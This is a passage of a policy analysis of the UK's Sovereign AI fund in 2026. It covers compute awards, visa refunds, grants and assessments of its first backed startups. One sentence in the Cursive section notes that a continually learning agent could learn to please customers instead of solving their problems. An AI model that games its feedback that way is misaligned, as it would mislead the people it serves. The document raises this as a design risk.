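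Some developers have needed far less than Meta. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train its V3 model, also from 2024, not counting earlier experiments. The fund's maximum award would cover just over a third of that. Such an award should be enough to train many specialised models, for example on biological data, or to adapt an existing open model.

### Who gets the time

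The fund requires AI research in the UK. It also assesses how much the work matters to British capability, whether the company has a route to growth, how good and ambitious the research is, and whether it needs large amounts of computing. Sovereign AI lists the fields it wants, including technology with both civilian and military uses.

The fund's published criteria do not include whether a company could have paid for the computing itself. Assessors for the cloud access call, by contrast, did score how much difference state support would make. Without such a test, free computing can go to companies that hardly need it. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) lists Ineffable Intelligence among the fund's companies "building on UK infrastructure". Ineffable had just raised $1.1bn, and the maximum award would save it no more than about a quarter of 1% of that. The same award could determine whether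 a startup with £3m in the bank trains a model at all.

Andy Hazell, who has a professional interest in public computing because he works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, gives a good example of why a country might want its own. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, days after releasing them. A US government export order had barred foreign nationals from using them. A British company with its own model, trained in Bristol and running on computers it controlled, could have carried on working. Cosine, one of the six launch recipients, is training a coding model for customers worried about losing access in this way.

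However, Isambard-AI provides only partial protection. The US government cannot easily switch off chips that are already in Bristol, but it could restrict sales of the new ones Britain would need to keep its supercomputers up to date.

### More applicants than hours

Startups could apply for AIRR time from March, a month before the fund's formal launch. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued this access at around £20m a year. Demand soon exceeded that, and by June the fund had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was for about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum. Granting every request would take up all of Isambard-AI, which universities also use, for about 17 months.

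That total probably overstates what the startups need. At £1 to £2 an hour, they were asking for computing worth between £67m and £134m, but it was free, so they had little reason to ask for less than they could use. Sovereign AI also did not say how many of the applicants met its criteria.

Sovereign AI announced in June that it would double the computing available to startups, but did not give the total before or after the increase. If the original allocation was worth £20m a year, it would have equalled 10 to 20 million GPU hours at commercial prices, or 15% to 30% of what startups had requested. Doubling it would cover 30% to 60%, so the fund would still have to turn down many applicants or give them less than they asked for.

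It is also unclear where the extra hours will come from. Isambard-AI did not grow in June, so giving startups more time on it leaves less for other users. The open access call, for example, had 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of the machine's maximum annual output, for all its projects in fields such as medicine, materials and nuclear fusion.

The two other possible sources were Zenith, a £36m machine that Cambridge formally opened in the same week as the announcement, and £250m of cloud credits, which Sovereign AI had said in May would become available later in the year. Zenith has roughly six times the performance of Dawn, the university's older AIRR machine. At £1 to £2 per GPU hour, the credits would buy 125 to 250 million hours, or two and a half to just over five years of Isambard-AI's output. Sovereign AI did not say how much of this would go to the startups it supports, or over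 how long.

Cloud credits would relieve the shortage quickly, because the cloud companies already have the chips. They would do less for sovereignty if startups spent them with American providers. In the July pilot, which aimed to support around 20 projects, companies could name a preferred cloud provider. The UK government planned to give details of the approved providers only to the winners.

The government plans to increase AIRR's capacity at least twenty-fold by 2030. If it does, requests on the scale of those in spring 2026 would take up less than a month of the system's time. But much of the new capacity may come too late for the fund's first startups. The fund's original four-year budget ends in March 2030, and a £750m supercomputer that is part of the expansion should start running that year.

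### Six named recipients

The government said at the launch that the fund would assess applications for computing time on a rolling basis, but the fund had closed the round by about early September. Its home page still advertised up to 1 million GPU hours per startup. Its updated offer page no longer states a maximum award and refers to the "initial round", which suggests there will be another.

Sovereign AI said the six launch awards totalled over 3 million GPU hours. AI Tech Connect reported that each company got the full 1 million hours, but that would total 6 million, so most of the awards were probably smaller. Three million hours is less than 5% of what startups had requested by June. It would cost £3m to £6m from a cloud provider, well below the tens of millions planned for the first year.

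The fund does not seem to have named any more startups that received only computing. When ministers announced the Ineffable investment in late April, Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* counted eight backed companies, the original seven plus Ineffable. On 3 August, the chip designer OLIX became the fifth company to receive equity investment. Those five and the six startups given computing at launch make 11 companies, with no change to the computing list since April. Sovereign AI named no new recipients when it announced the doubling, and its offer page lists none.

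The fund may have made awards that it has not announced, especially as it was already talking to about 30 firms in April. If it has not, it doubled its allocation after using only a small part of it, and was held back by the work of choosing and setting up recipients rather than by the supply of chips. Publishing the number of GPU hours that startups have used would show which is true without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

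### Free visas, paid for in arrears

Companies that receive investment get the one-day decisions and ten free visas, which use existing types of visa. Lewis Silkin's *New sovereign venture fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026) describes the one-day decision as in effect a "super priority service", a faster service that the Home Office already sells. Recruits still have to qualify, collect documents and move to Britain, so the law firm expects new staff to start within weeks rather than days.

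The visas are free only in the end. Under the UK government's *Sovereign AI Visa Reimbursement Scheme*, the company pays the fees and can claim them back once the recruit has the visa and has started work in a British research job. The refund covers:

- the visa application and the certificate that a sponsoring employer needs;
- the health surcharge that migrants pay towards the NHS;
- the skills charge that employers pay when they sponsor a worker;
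- any fee for a faster decision.

A company can claim for ten recruits until 31 March 2030, provided they start after it has signed its investment agreement with the fund.

Lewis Silkin puts the cost of a visa at £3,000 to £14,000 per person, so refunding ten would be worth £30,000 to £140,000. The higher figure is less than 3% of a £5m investment. If the fund backed 50 companies and each claimed the maximum, it would spend £7m, or 1.4% of its £500m. A senior AI researcher's salary can easily exceed the cost of all ten visas, so the refund alone is unlikely to change where a company hires.

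Other young companies can get some of this help too. In June 2026 the government began refunding visa fees for growing firms in clean energy, life sciences and digital technology, up to £25,000 a year and £5,000 per recruit, including the recruit's family (*UK Launches Visa Fee Reimbursement for Scale-Up Businesses*, from EIG Law). A company cannot claim from both this general scheme and the fund's. If it hired ten people over two years with visa fees of £3,000 each, it could recover the full £30,000 from either scheme. If the fees were £14,000 each, the fund would repay £140,000 and the general scheme at most £50,000. The fund's scheme is therefore worth most to companies whose recruits need the most expensive visas. The general scheme also has a limited budget and pays companies in the order they apply.

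The fund's scheme covers at least six types of visa. The most common for hiring engineers is the Skilled Worker visa, which requires a graduate-level job with a licensed employer and a salary of at least £41,700 for most new applicants, or more if the usual pay for the job is higher. A startup without a licence to sponsor workers has to wait to get one first, even with the one-day promise. The Global Talent visa has no minimum salary and does not tie the holder to an employer, but applicants normally need an approved body to endorse them as a leader or potential leader in their field. Recent graduates of certain top foreign universities can come without a job offer for two years, or three with a PhD. The scheme also covers founders with an endorsed business idea.

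Companies with equity investment also get a contact in the Home Office who can deal with delays, and an introduction to the Global Talent Taskforce, a government team that recruits leading researchers and entrepreneurs and helps them move. This support may be more useful than the money. For a startup competing with a Californian laboratory for a particular scientist, a quick answer could matter more than £14,000.

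Startups that have only computing time, a grant or a public contract from the fund can reclaim visa fees for up to five recruits if they pass a further test. Officials consider where the company is registered, where its headquarters, founders and senior managers are, how many of its technical staff work in Britain, how much tax it is likely to pay there and its future plans in the UK. This is a fuller test of a company's ties to Britain than the fund has published for investments of up to £10m, although these startups can reclaim at most about £70,000.

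### Paying startups to become British companies

Kendall's offer to pay legal fees is for startups that "flip", or move their legal home to Britain. Typically, the founders set up a British company, and the American company's shareholders swap their shares for shares in it. The British company then owns the American one. Lawyers have to rewrite the agreements with investors, replace employees' share options and check who owns the company's patents and software. British founders have often done the reverse, creating an American parent company because American investors preferred one.

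The offer could remove a nuisance for a young company with few shareholders. It would help an older company less, because more investors have to agree and the tax bill may be larger than the legal fees. A company can also remain American for US tax purposes after a flip if the same people own it and too little of its business is in Britain.

Becoming a British company may bring in some tax revenue and make the firm eligible for schemes that require UK registration. But it does not move any engineers to Britain, and the shareholders can still sell to a foreign buyer. The fund's offer page covers visas, computing, grants and contracts but does not mention legal fees, so it is unclear how a company would claim them, whether there is a limit or whether any company has claimed them.

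### Grants for datasets and robot laboratories

The first round of the fund's Strategic Assets Grants opened on the evening of the launch and covered high-value datasets for AI and laboratories in which machines do much of the experimental work. In the most advanced of these laboratories, software studies each result and chooses the next experiment, so the laboratory can run day and night. The unit had earlier used the UK government's *Sovereign AI open call autonomous labs preliminary market engagement* to ask for ideas on how it could speed up work on such laboratories.

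The round had £9m in total for grants of £1m to £9m each, so it could fund nine projects at the minimum or one at the maximum. In 2025 the unit had given nearly as much, £8m, to the drug-discovery dataset OpenBind alone. Companies, universities, charities and research organisations could apply, alone or in groups. The lead applicant had to be registered in the UK and the work had to take place there, although foreign organisations could join as partners.

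Applications went through three stages:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, and officials aimed to check it within three working days.
2. Those who passed sent a full application by 7 May or 5 June. Assessors scored it out of five on technical feasibility, impact, management, and cost and value for money.
3. Proposals that scored at least four on every criterion went to the fund's Investment Committee, which scored how well they fitted the fund's strategy and made the final decision.

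A proposal scoring 5, 5, 5 and 3 would fail, while one scoring four 4s would pass despite its lower total. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting public money on a laboratory that never works. It also favours safe projects over brilliant ones with one serious weakness, which is almost the opposite of how venture investors choose companies.

The UK government could pay the full cost if the creator would not make money from the asset and would open it to everyone on equal terms. If the creator expected to profit, the grant normally covered up to half, and the rest had to come from private sources. The grant could rise to 70% if the project would not go ahead with less, the applicant asked for the minimum necessary, and others would have a firm right to use the asset.

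Suppose an automated laboratory costs £6m to build. A university that opened it to all users could receive the full £6m. A company that planned to charge for its use could normally receive up to £3m, or £4.2m if it met the extra conditions. The grant would cover building and testing the laboratory but not running it afterwards, so the university would need another source of money for staff and materials.

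CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026) makes a good case for these grants: a shared dataset or laboratory lowers costs for many companies, not just the one that builds it. The state can also pay for one without guessing which startup will succeed.

The assets with the most generous funding are also the hardest for Britain to keep to itself, since foreign companies with far more computing power can train on an open dataset too. Britain would still gain skilled staff and a head start for the researchers who built the dataset. A laboratory gives it a firmer advantage, because users have to send their work to a building in the UK that can handle only a limited amount each day.

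Another possible problem is that the same committee also chooses the fund's investments. Sovereign AI says the grants should help "prospective portfolio companies", so the committee might fund a dataset that makes one of its own investments more valuable. That could be good for taxpayers, but a rival startup that applied for the same money could reasonably doubt that it had competed on equal terms. The separate scoring at the second stage provides some protection, since the committee sees only proposals that have passed it.

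Applicants in the June round could expect a decision by about early July. The fund's offer page later marked the round as closed without naming any winners. The government hoped to begin expanding the programme towards its £160m maximum later in 2026.

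## April 2026: the seven companies announced at the launch

Of the seven startups that ministers named at the launch, only Callosum sold shares to the state. The other six, Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, received supercomputer time but no money. News coverage often missed this difference. Computer Weekly opened *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* by describing a cohort getting "money and computing resources". Pharmaphorum ran the headline *Neurology, biomanufacturing startups bag UK AI funding* on a story about the scheme, although Prima Mente and Twig Bio had received only supercomputer time.

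The UK government said it chose the six through an open competition, using much the same criteria as the fund publishes for computing time, but it gave no scores. The only explanation for choosing Callosum is a short one in Sovereign AI's *Our first investment* (2026), which praises "deep technical infrastructure" built and anchored in the UK.

Callosum and Prima Mente have published papers and performance figures that outsiders can examine. The government's descriptions of the other five companies contain no measured results, so any assessment of them depends more on whether their ideas are plausible.

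### Why one job might need several kinds of chip

Callosum writes software that divides an AI task among different models and different makes of chip. Its founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, met around 2019 as neuroscience PhD students at Cambridge, and they named the company after the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They argue that a brain works by combining many specialised types of cell, and that AI computing should do the same instead of relying on identical Nvidia GPUs.

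There is a solid engineering reason to mix chips, though the comparison with the brain proves little by itself. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers a question in two stages. Prefill processes the whole question at once, then decode writes the answer one token at a time. Amazon (2026) explained how the stages differ when it announced a system that uses a separate chip for each. Prefill takes a lot of calculation, which a chip can do in parallel. Decode takes little calculation, but the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for every new token, so its speed depends on how fast the memory is.

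Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each of which takes up one byte. A chip can fetch 3.5 trillion bytes a second from memory and do 1,000 trillion calculations a second. Fetching the whole model for each token takes a fiftieth of a second, so the chip can produce at most 50 tokens a second for one user. Each token needs about two calculations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, so the chip could calculate about 7,000 tokens a second and is using less than 1% of its calculating power.

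To read a question of 2,000 tokens, the same chip fetches the model once and uses it for every token. Fetching still takes 0.02 seconds, but the calculations take 0.28 seconds, so they are now the bottleneck. A second chip with ten times the memory speed could write 500 tokens a second, but it would hardly read the question any faster.

In practice the waste is smaller, because a chip that serves many users at once can share each fetch among them. Passing work between chips also takes time and requires a fast network. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* notes that splitting the stages suits large, stable workloads, but that a single system is still ideal for the mixed workloads most customers have. The general point still seems sound. *Agentic AI for Heterogeneous System Design Across Chip, Scale-Up, and Scale-Out Domains* (2026) starts from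 the observation that no single combination of chip and network works well for every phase of AI work.

The market for such software is growing too. Deloitte estimated that inference would account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 (Kahn, 2026, *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*).

### What Callosum's software has to decide

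Callosum applies the same idea to longer tasks, such as an AI agent that books travel or processes invoices. Its first product, Tailored Inference, splits a task into steps called blocks. It sends each block to the model best suited to it and runs each model on the chip that suits it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026).

In a talk written up as *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (Bertagnoli, 2026), one of Callosum's engineers gave the example of an online shopping agent that sometimes needs a closer look at a picture on a web page. Deciding what the picture shows may take a large model, but zooming in does not, so Callosum uses a much smaller model for that step. For that kind of subtask alone, Bertagnoli reported an 11-fold gain in speed and a 43-fold cut in cost.

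Choosing the model is the risky part. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a leading model costs 10p a step and gets 99% of steps right. The task costs £1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the software gives seven of the steps to a small model that costs 1p a step and gets 95% right, the task costs 37p but succeeds only 68% of the time. A customer who can spot failed tasks and run them again still saves money, paying about 55p for each success instead of £1.11. But the saving is not worth it if a failure sends a payment to the wrong account, and Achterberg told Kahn that automating payments is among the problems the company works on.

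The software therefore has to estimate how hard each step is before any model has tried it. Callosum's engineers first wrote these assignments by hand, and later added a layer that predicts the best model and chip automatically. Bertagnoli did not explain how the predictor works or how often it is right. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, warns that simply spreading an agent's work over mixed hardware can make it inefficient or cause it to fail. The system in that paper treats a task as a graph of dependent steps and solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest way to place them.

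### How strong is the evidence?

When Callosum came out of stealth in February 2026, it claimed twice the accuracy, seven times the speed and a quarter of the cost of identical hardware on complex tasks. DataCentreNews UK noted that the company had not given a technical breakdown of the test, though more specific figures have followed.

| Task | Compared with | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over long documents, on Cerebras chips | GPT-5.2 | 5 times faster | 14% |
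| The same, on SambaNova chips | GPT-5.2 | 3 times faster | 8% |
| Online shopping, small vision model plus GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 alone | 3 times faster | 27% |
| Financial services work | One leading model on GPUs | 4 times faster | 30% |

The first three rows come from Bertagnoli's talk and the last from Norrsken VC's *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* (2026). Norrsken has invested in Callosum, so every figure comes from somebody who gains if the company does well. In the talk, Bertagnoli did not say how accurate the cheaper set-ups were on the long documents. On web tasks, Bertagnoli reported an 18% relative improvement over a system using GPT-5.2, which could mean a rise from 50% of tasks completed to 59%. Norrsken reported a 10% improvement in task success for the financial work.

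A bigger problem is that the comparisons change several things at once. DCVC, an American venture firm that also invested, cites a test in which the open model Llama 70B on a Cerebras chip matched the accuracy of ChatGPT 5 at five times the speed and a fifth of the cost. The test used a smaller model and a faster chip. The result is useful to customers, but they could get the same benefit by renting the Cerebras chip directly. To show what mixing chips adds, Callosum would have to run the same set of models twice, once on identical GPUs and once on a mixture. If most of the saving comes from using smaller models for easy steps, customers could get it while still using only Nvidia chips.

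*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) sets out the company's theoretical case, using simulations but no measurements of real chips. Each simulated worker has a bell curve of skills, centred on one point of a circle of possible tasks. The system does well if the combined curves match the demand for work around the circle. Fixed hardware makes it harder for a worker to move away from its assigned point.

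Six workers with identical hardware scored 0.69 out of 1. With hardware matched perfectly to the tasks, they scored 0.94, close to the 0.99 they reached when free to specialise. Small random mismatches cut the score from 0.94 to 0.81, so a buyer who chooses the wrong mixture still does better than with identical hardware but loses about half of the gain.

A second simulation increased the number of workers from 2 to 25. The mixed system was close to its best with four, while the uniform one caught up at about eleven and did equally well from then on. Artis and colleagues present this as evidence that uniform systems waste resources, which is fair, since the uniform system needed nearly three times as many workers to reach the same result. But the set-up largely guarantees this outcome, because demand had two peaks and the researchers placed every identical worker's hardware exactly halfway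 between them, where it suited neither. A GPU that handles both kinds of work fairly well would have competed better with the mixed system.

Large companies have reached similar conclusions about mixing chips. Nvidia announced a system containing several kinds of accelerator on 16 March 2026, less than three weeks after Callosum first shared the paper. Artis and colleagues call this validation, but it also means Callosum has competition. DCVC argues that cloud companies are poor at combining rival chips because they want to sell their own, yet Amazon had announced its pairing with Cerebras three days before Nvidia announced its system. To have an advantage, Callosum would have to work across all of the suppliers, or predict better than they do which chip a task needs.

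A more independent test may come from ARIA, the state research funder. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes a laboratory, funded with £50m from ARIA and £20m from DBIST, that builds racks of experimental hardware and compares them with commercial systems. Callosum is the technology partner for a rack that combines different accelerators. The laboratory will compare the whole system under real workloads, a comparison missing from Callosum's own figures. In September, *Scaling Compute* reported plans for a new rack every six months but gave no results for Callosum's.

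### $100m in August

Callosum raised $10.25m in February 2026 in a round led by Plural, a European venture firm, and also has a research grant from ARIA. On 20 August it announced a further $100m in one of the largest seed rounds in European history. The London firm Atomico led the round, and the Sovereign AI Fund took part alongside Plural, DCVC and Norrsken. The valuation, the fund's contribution and the size of its stake were not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*. It is unclear whether the fund bought more shares in August or whether the round includes its April investment.

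If the fund stayed within its usual maximum of £10m, or about $13.5m, it supplied less than 14% of the August round. Talks about a round of that size became public in May, a month after the launch. Such early interest is good for the value of the state's shares, but it suggests Callosum would have found money without the state. The government's early backing may have reassured other investors, though Plural had invested before the fund did and Atomico is used to judging startups for itself.

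The company has also gained many partners. Lunden (2026), in *Callosum raises $100M to build an alternative to winner-takes-all in AI*, named Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon's cloud business and the South Korean chipmaker Rebellions among them, but no developers of AI models. She could not tell whether the product was commercially available. Norrsken said on the same day that it was already in production, and DCVC said that fast-growing companies were using it, but neither named a customer.

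Atomico told Lunden that if work can move freely among many models and chips, "no single vendor holds a chokepoint". That helps customers worried about Nvidia's prices or delivery times. It protects them less from the US government, because most of the well-known chipmakers on the list are American. Cerebras (2026) advertised its partnership with Callosum as a way to expand its customer base in Europe. A product partly funded by the British state may therefore lead European customers to buy more American chips, from a wider range of American companies.

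The better argument for sovereignty is that Callosum could help new British chips enter the market. A new chip may be fast and still fail because customers don't want to rewrite their software for it. If Callosum's customers could try the chip without changing their applications, its designer could find a first buyer more easily. The fund has since invested in two British chip designers, OLIX and Fractile, and Callosum could be worth more to Britain alongside them than by itself.

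### Prima Mente reads the marks on DNA

Prima Mente trains models on DNA methylation. Cells attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to one of the four letters of the genetic code, and these tags help control which genes are active. A brain cell and a liver cell in the same person carry almost identical DNA but different patterns of tags.

This could let doctors detect brain disease from a blood sample. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the bloodstream, and the tags on each fragment show which type of cell it came from. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* explains that doctors might want this because existing blood tests detect the proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, or general damage to nerve cells, but reveal little about which parts of the brain are affected or how quickly cells are dying.

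The company's main model, Pleiades, learns patterns in tagged DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The largest of its three versions has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente described the model in a 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, and in a 2026 paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to the conference paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the company trained the models on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, and they beat leading DNA models at tasks such as finding the regions that control genes. Larger versions did better on every task, which is the best argument for giving the company more computing power.

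The fund's awards are big enough to matter in biology, though not in general-purpose chatbots. Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so the largest Pleiades, with 7 billion parameters and 1.9 trillion tokens, needs about 80 billion trillion calculations. A GPU that averages 400 trillion a second would take around 55,000 hours. By this rough estimate, an award of 1 million GPU hours could train the model 18 times, although experiments and failed runs would use up many of the hours.

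The medical results are promising but early. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Pleiades could reconstruct DNA fragments from blood with 83% of the letters correct and make the signal from particular cell types up to 20 times stronger. The stronger signal matters because few of the fragments in blood come from the brain.

Prima Mente reported that Pleiades distinguished Alzheimer's patients from other people with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, then investigated how Pleiades distinguished the two groups. It found that the length of the DNA fragments was an important clue, and a simple model that used only fragment lengths scored 0.78.

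By studying the large model Pleiades, Goodfire found a possible new sign of Alzheimer's that is cheap to measure. But if the two scores are comparable, most of the accuracy on this task seems to be achievable without Pleiades. Goodfire described its work as a pilot study, so the 0.78 result also needs testing on more patients.

Neither score is high enough for screening the public. A test with an AUROC of 0.82 might correctly identify about 75% of patients and 75% of healthy people. If 1,000 people took it and 40 had the disease, it would find 30 of them and wrongly flag 240 others, so only 11% of the positive results would be right. That share would be higher among people who already had memory problems, because many more of them would have the disease.

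The government did not specify which model Prima Mente would train with its award. One candidate is Parthenon, a simulation of a cell that the company is building to find drug targets in microglia, the brain's immune cells. The company also wants to add data on proteins and gene activity. Its co-founder Ravi Solanki says research partnerships with Oxford, Imperial and Edinburgh, along with the free computing, make Britain the right place for this work.

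The company also won $1m in March 2026 in a competition run by the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative, which drew more than 180 entries. In May, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2026) included it in an announcement of Longitude Prize awards for research on ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. King's College London said the company would lead its own team, with a King's clinician providing expertise. These awards show that expert judges rate the research highly, but they are not evidence that the supercomputer time has produced anything yet, since the competition was over by the launch and Pleiades dates from 2025.

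A good blood test would help the NHS and perhaps British exports, but it would do little to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign AI.

### Cosine and Doubleword: models that stay in the building

Many defence and government networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, to stop anyone stealing data remotely. Programmers on these networks cannot use the usual AI coding assistants, which send code to a model in someone else's data centre.

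Cosine makes coding agents that run entirely on the customer's own computers. A coding agent searches a large program for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. If the customer's network is isolated, the model, the agent and the test tools all have to run inside it, and Cosine cannot fix problems from outside.

Cosine's co-founder Yang Li said the company had spent two years promising defence contractors a model trained on the old code behind "Britain's most sensitive systems". This speciality is sensible because much of that code may be in older languages or follow conventions found in no public program, and a general model will have seen little of either. The award lets Cosine train its model on British hardware. But secret code presumably can't be put on a university supercomputer shared by many organisations, so the company would probably have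 to finish the training on the customer's own machines.

The UK government said that Cosine's models and agents "top public benchmarks", but it named no benchmark and gave no score in its press release. Public benchmarks would be a weak guide here anyway, because they mostly test common programming languages and well-documented projects. It would be more informative to compare Cosine's agent with a model that anyone can download, in a trial on an old defence system.

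That comparison also matters for sovereignty, because a foreign open model can run on an isolated network too, and its developer cannot switch it off once a customer has a copy. If Cosine adapts such a model, Britain gains a supplier that can train, check and repair it, but still depends on foreign developers for the next generation. Training a leading coding model from scratch would end that dependence, but would probably take far more computing than the fund has given all six companies combined.

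Doubleword, led by its co-founder and chief executive Meryem Arik, makes tools that help organisations run models on computers they control, record how staff use those models, and get more work from each chip. The government says the tools let regulated businesses and public bodies run and audit models without depending on a foreign cloud company.

The usual way to save money is to process many requests together. In the earlier example, a chip could write only 50 tokens a second for one user because it had to fetch the whole model for each token. If it serves 40 users with each fetch, it writes close to 2,000 tokens a second in total, at little extra cost. Requests that can wait an hour, such as summarising a day's letters, are the easiest to group. Another method is to store each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces the amount to fetch but may make the model slightly worse.

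A small organisation that runs its own model has few requests to group together, and its chips may sit idle at night, while a cloud company can fill its chips with work from thousands of customers. Doubleword therefore has to make up for a cost disadvantage before a hospital or council saves money by leaving the cloud. The government described Doubleword's supercomputer time as support for "sovereign inference infrastructure" without saying what the company would run. The time may be for testing how well the company's tools work with large models on many chips.

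Doubleword and Callosum both sell cheaper inference. Callosum gains most by reaching many clouds and chipmakers, while Doubleword's appeal is that a customer can keep everything in one place. Doubleword offers a public body better protection if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service, because the customer already has the model and the machines. The customer would still need foreign chips when the old ones wear out.

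### Cursive and Odyssey bet on new kinds of model

Cursive wants to build AI agents that keep improving as people use them. A company can give an ordinary AI model notes about past conversations, but the model's parameters stay the same until the developer trains it again. Talfan Evans, a co-founder, left DeepMind to start Cursive, and the government says the founders are senior former DeepMind staff who helped build some of Google's most advanced AI.

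Two problems have held this idea back. A model that adjusts its parameters to learn something new can lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It also needs a reliable signal of whether it did well. A coding agent can run a test, but an agent that writes to customers may have only their reactions to go on, and could learn to please them instead of solving their problems. An agent that keeps changing is also harder to approve for use in a bank or a hospital, because it soon differs from the version that passed the safety tests.

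The public accounts of Cursive's product are hard to reconcile. The government describes models that predict behaviour and reason over long tasks, while the University of Bristol, whose supercomputer provides the computing time, says Cursive "powers real-time content and experiences on the internet". Both could be true of a company that adapts websites to their visitors. But defence planners and online shops would want such a product for very different reasons, and its strategic value is difficult to judge without knowing which group Cursive is prioritising. Evans said the computing time would let the company test ideas at scale, which suggests it is still at the research stage.

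Odyssey, founded by the British researchers Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, builds world models, which learn from sights, sounds and words how a scene changes over time and predict what will happen next. An ordinary video generator can make a complete clip from a description, but a world model has to respond to the user as it runs. If the user turns left, it must produce the view to the left, and the same street should still be there when the user turns back.

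This is difficult because the model must be both fast and consistent. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and one minute takes 1,800 predictions in a row. Each prediction builds on earlier ones, so a small mistake can grow until the street no longer makes sense. Training larger models on more video may reduce such errors, so Odyssey has a clear use for supercomputer time.

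If the models become reliable, a drone or robot could practise in simulation before anyone risked it in the real world. The government mentions defence, autonomous systems and simulation as uses. Engineers would first have to show that a machine trained in a simulation behaves properly outside it, since a simulation can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. The government also describes Odyssey's field as one where "early sovereign investment matters", although it gave the company computing power and did not invest in it. Odyssey operates in California as well as Britain, so it could easily use what it learns on a British supercomputer to build its business abroad.

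### Twig Bio's model for designing microbes

Manufacturers already use yeast and bacteria to make products such as insulin and enzymes. Twig Bio wants to make many more ingredients this way. Engineers change a microbe's genes so that it turns a raw material such as sugar into the substance they want. Each altered version is called a strain.

There are too many possible strains to test them all. If a microbe has 1,000 genes that might affect production and an engineer wants to alter five of them, there are about 8 trillion combinations, even if each gene can change in only one way. A laboratory that tested 1,000 a week would need about 160 million years. Twig's model, CANOPY, is meant to predict which designs are worth testing. Automated equipment then builds and tests them, and the results become new training data for the model.

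This may give Twig an advantage that a richer company could not simply buy. Biological models often lack good measurements, particularly of designs that failed, because scientists seldom publish them. Russ Tucker, the founder and chief executive, says the company has already built the datasets for CANOPY and that the award will let it train larger versions. If he is right, Twig was held back mainly by a lack of computing power, which is the problem the awards are meant to solve.

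The published description does not cover how often CANOPY's designs work or how they compare with those of experienced engineers. The most useful figure would be the number of strains Twig has to build, with and without the model, to reach a given yield. A strain that does well in a laboratory dish can still do badly in a 10,000-litre tank, where oxygen and heat spread unevenly, and the government describes CANOPY as moving from a validated prototype towards industrial use. Twig could make Britain less reliant on imported ingredients if companies build the factories there, but it would have little effect on the country's dependence on foreign AI.

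### Where the seven fit

All seven companies work on models or on the systems that run them, which fits the fund's aim of backing ambitious technical work. The founders tend to come from research. Callosum grew out of doctoral work at Cambridge, and Cursive out of DeepMind. Research is a British strength, but this background means the companies have more scientific promise than evidence of sales.

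The fund published its five priority fields in May, after choosing these companies. The table shows how they fit.

| Company | Support at launch | Priority field | Foreign dependence it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Equity | Efficient computing | Reliance on one chipmaker or model developer |
| Prima Mente | Computing | Medical research | Very little |
| Cosine | Computing | No close match | Reliance on foreign coding services in defence |
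| Doubleword | Computing | Efficient computing | Reliance on foreign cloud companies |
| Cursive | Computing | Next-generation models | Unclear until it has a product |
| Odyssey | Computing | Next-generation models | Reliance on foreign simulation tools, if it stays |
| Twig Bio | Computing | AI for science | Imported ingredients more than AI |

The obvious gap is AI governance and safety. None of the seven companies exists mainly to test AI systems or make them safer, although Doubleword's tools for recording and auditing how people use a model are relevant to it. The fund did not back a chip designer until its later investments, despite the government's promise to buy British chips. Cosine fits national security better than any of the five fields, which suggests that the committee treats the list as a guide.

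Of the seven companies, Cosine and Doubleword would probably do the most to directly reduce dependence on foreign AI, because their customers could keep working if a foreign supplier withdrew. That benefit depends on public bodies using the products, not on the state owning shares. The Ministry of Defence and the NHS are natural customers for software that runs on closed networks or keeps data on the premises, and a contract would give each company both revenue and a demanding test of its product. The launch offer included "early procurement opportunities", which could be worth more to these two companies than another million GPU hours.

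## May to November 2026: the investments made after the launch

After Callosum, the fund mostly took small shares of very large funding rounds. By late November 2026 it had added eight companies: Ineffable Intelligence, Isomorphic Labs, CuspAI, OLIX, Augur, Potential Sciences, Fractile and Agon. It had agreed the Ineffable deal before the launch, so it added the other seven in about seven months. At that rate, the total would reach about 49 by March 2030, in line with the early plan to back 40 to 50.

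The government has not disclosed what the fund paid for any of its stakes. The table shows what £10m, the top of the fund's usual range, would have bought in each round. It leaves out Augur and includes Callosum's August round. During this period £10m was worth $13m to $13.5m. Where the valuation is unknown, the size of the round still sets an upper limit on the fund's share, because investors value a company at more than the cash they have just put in.

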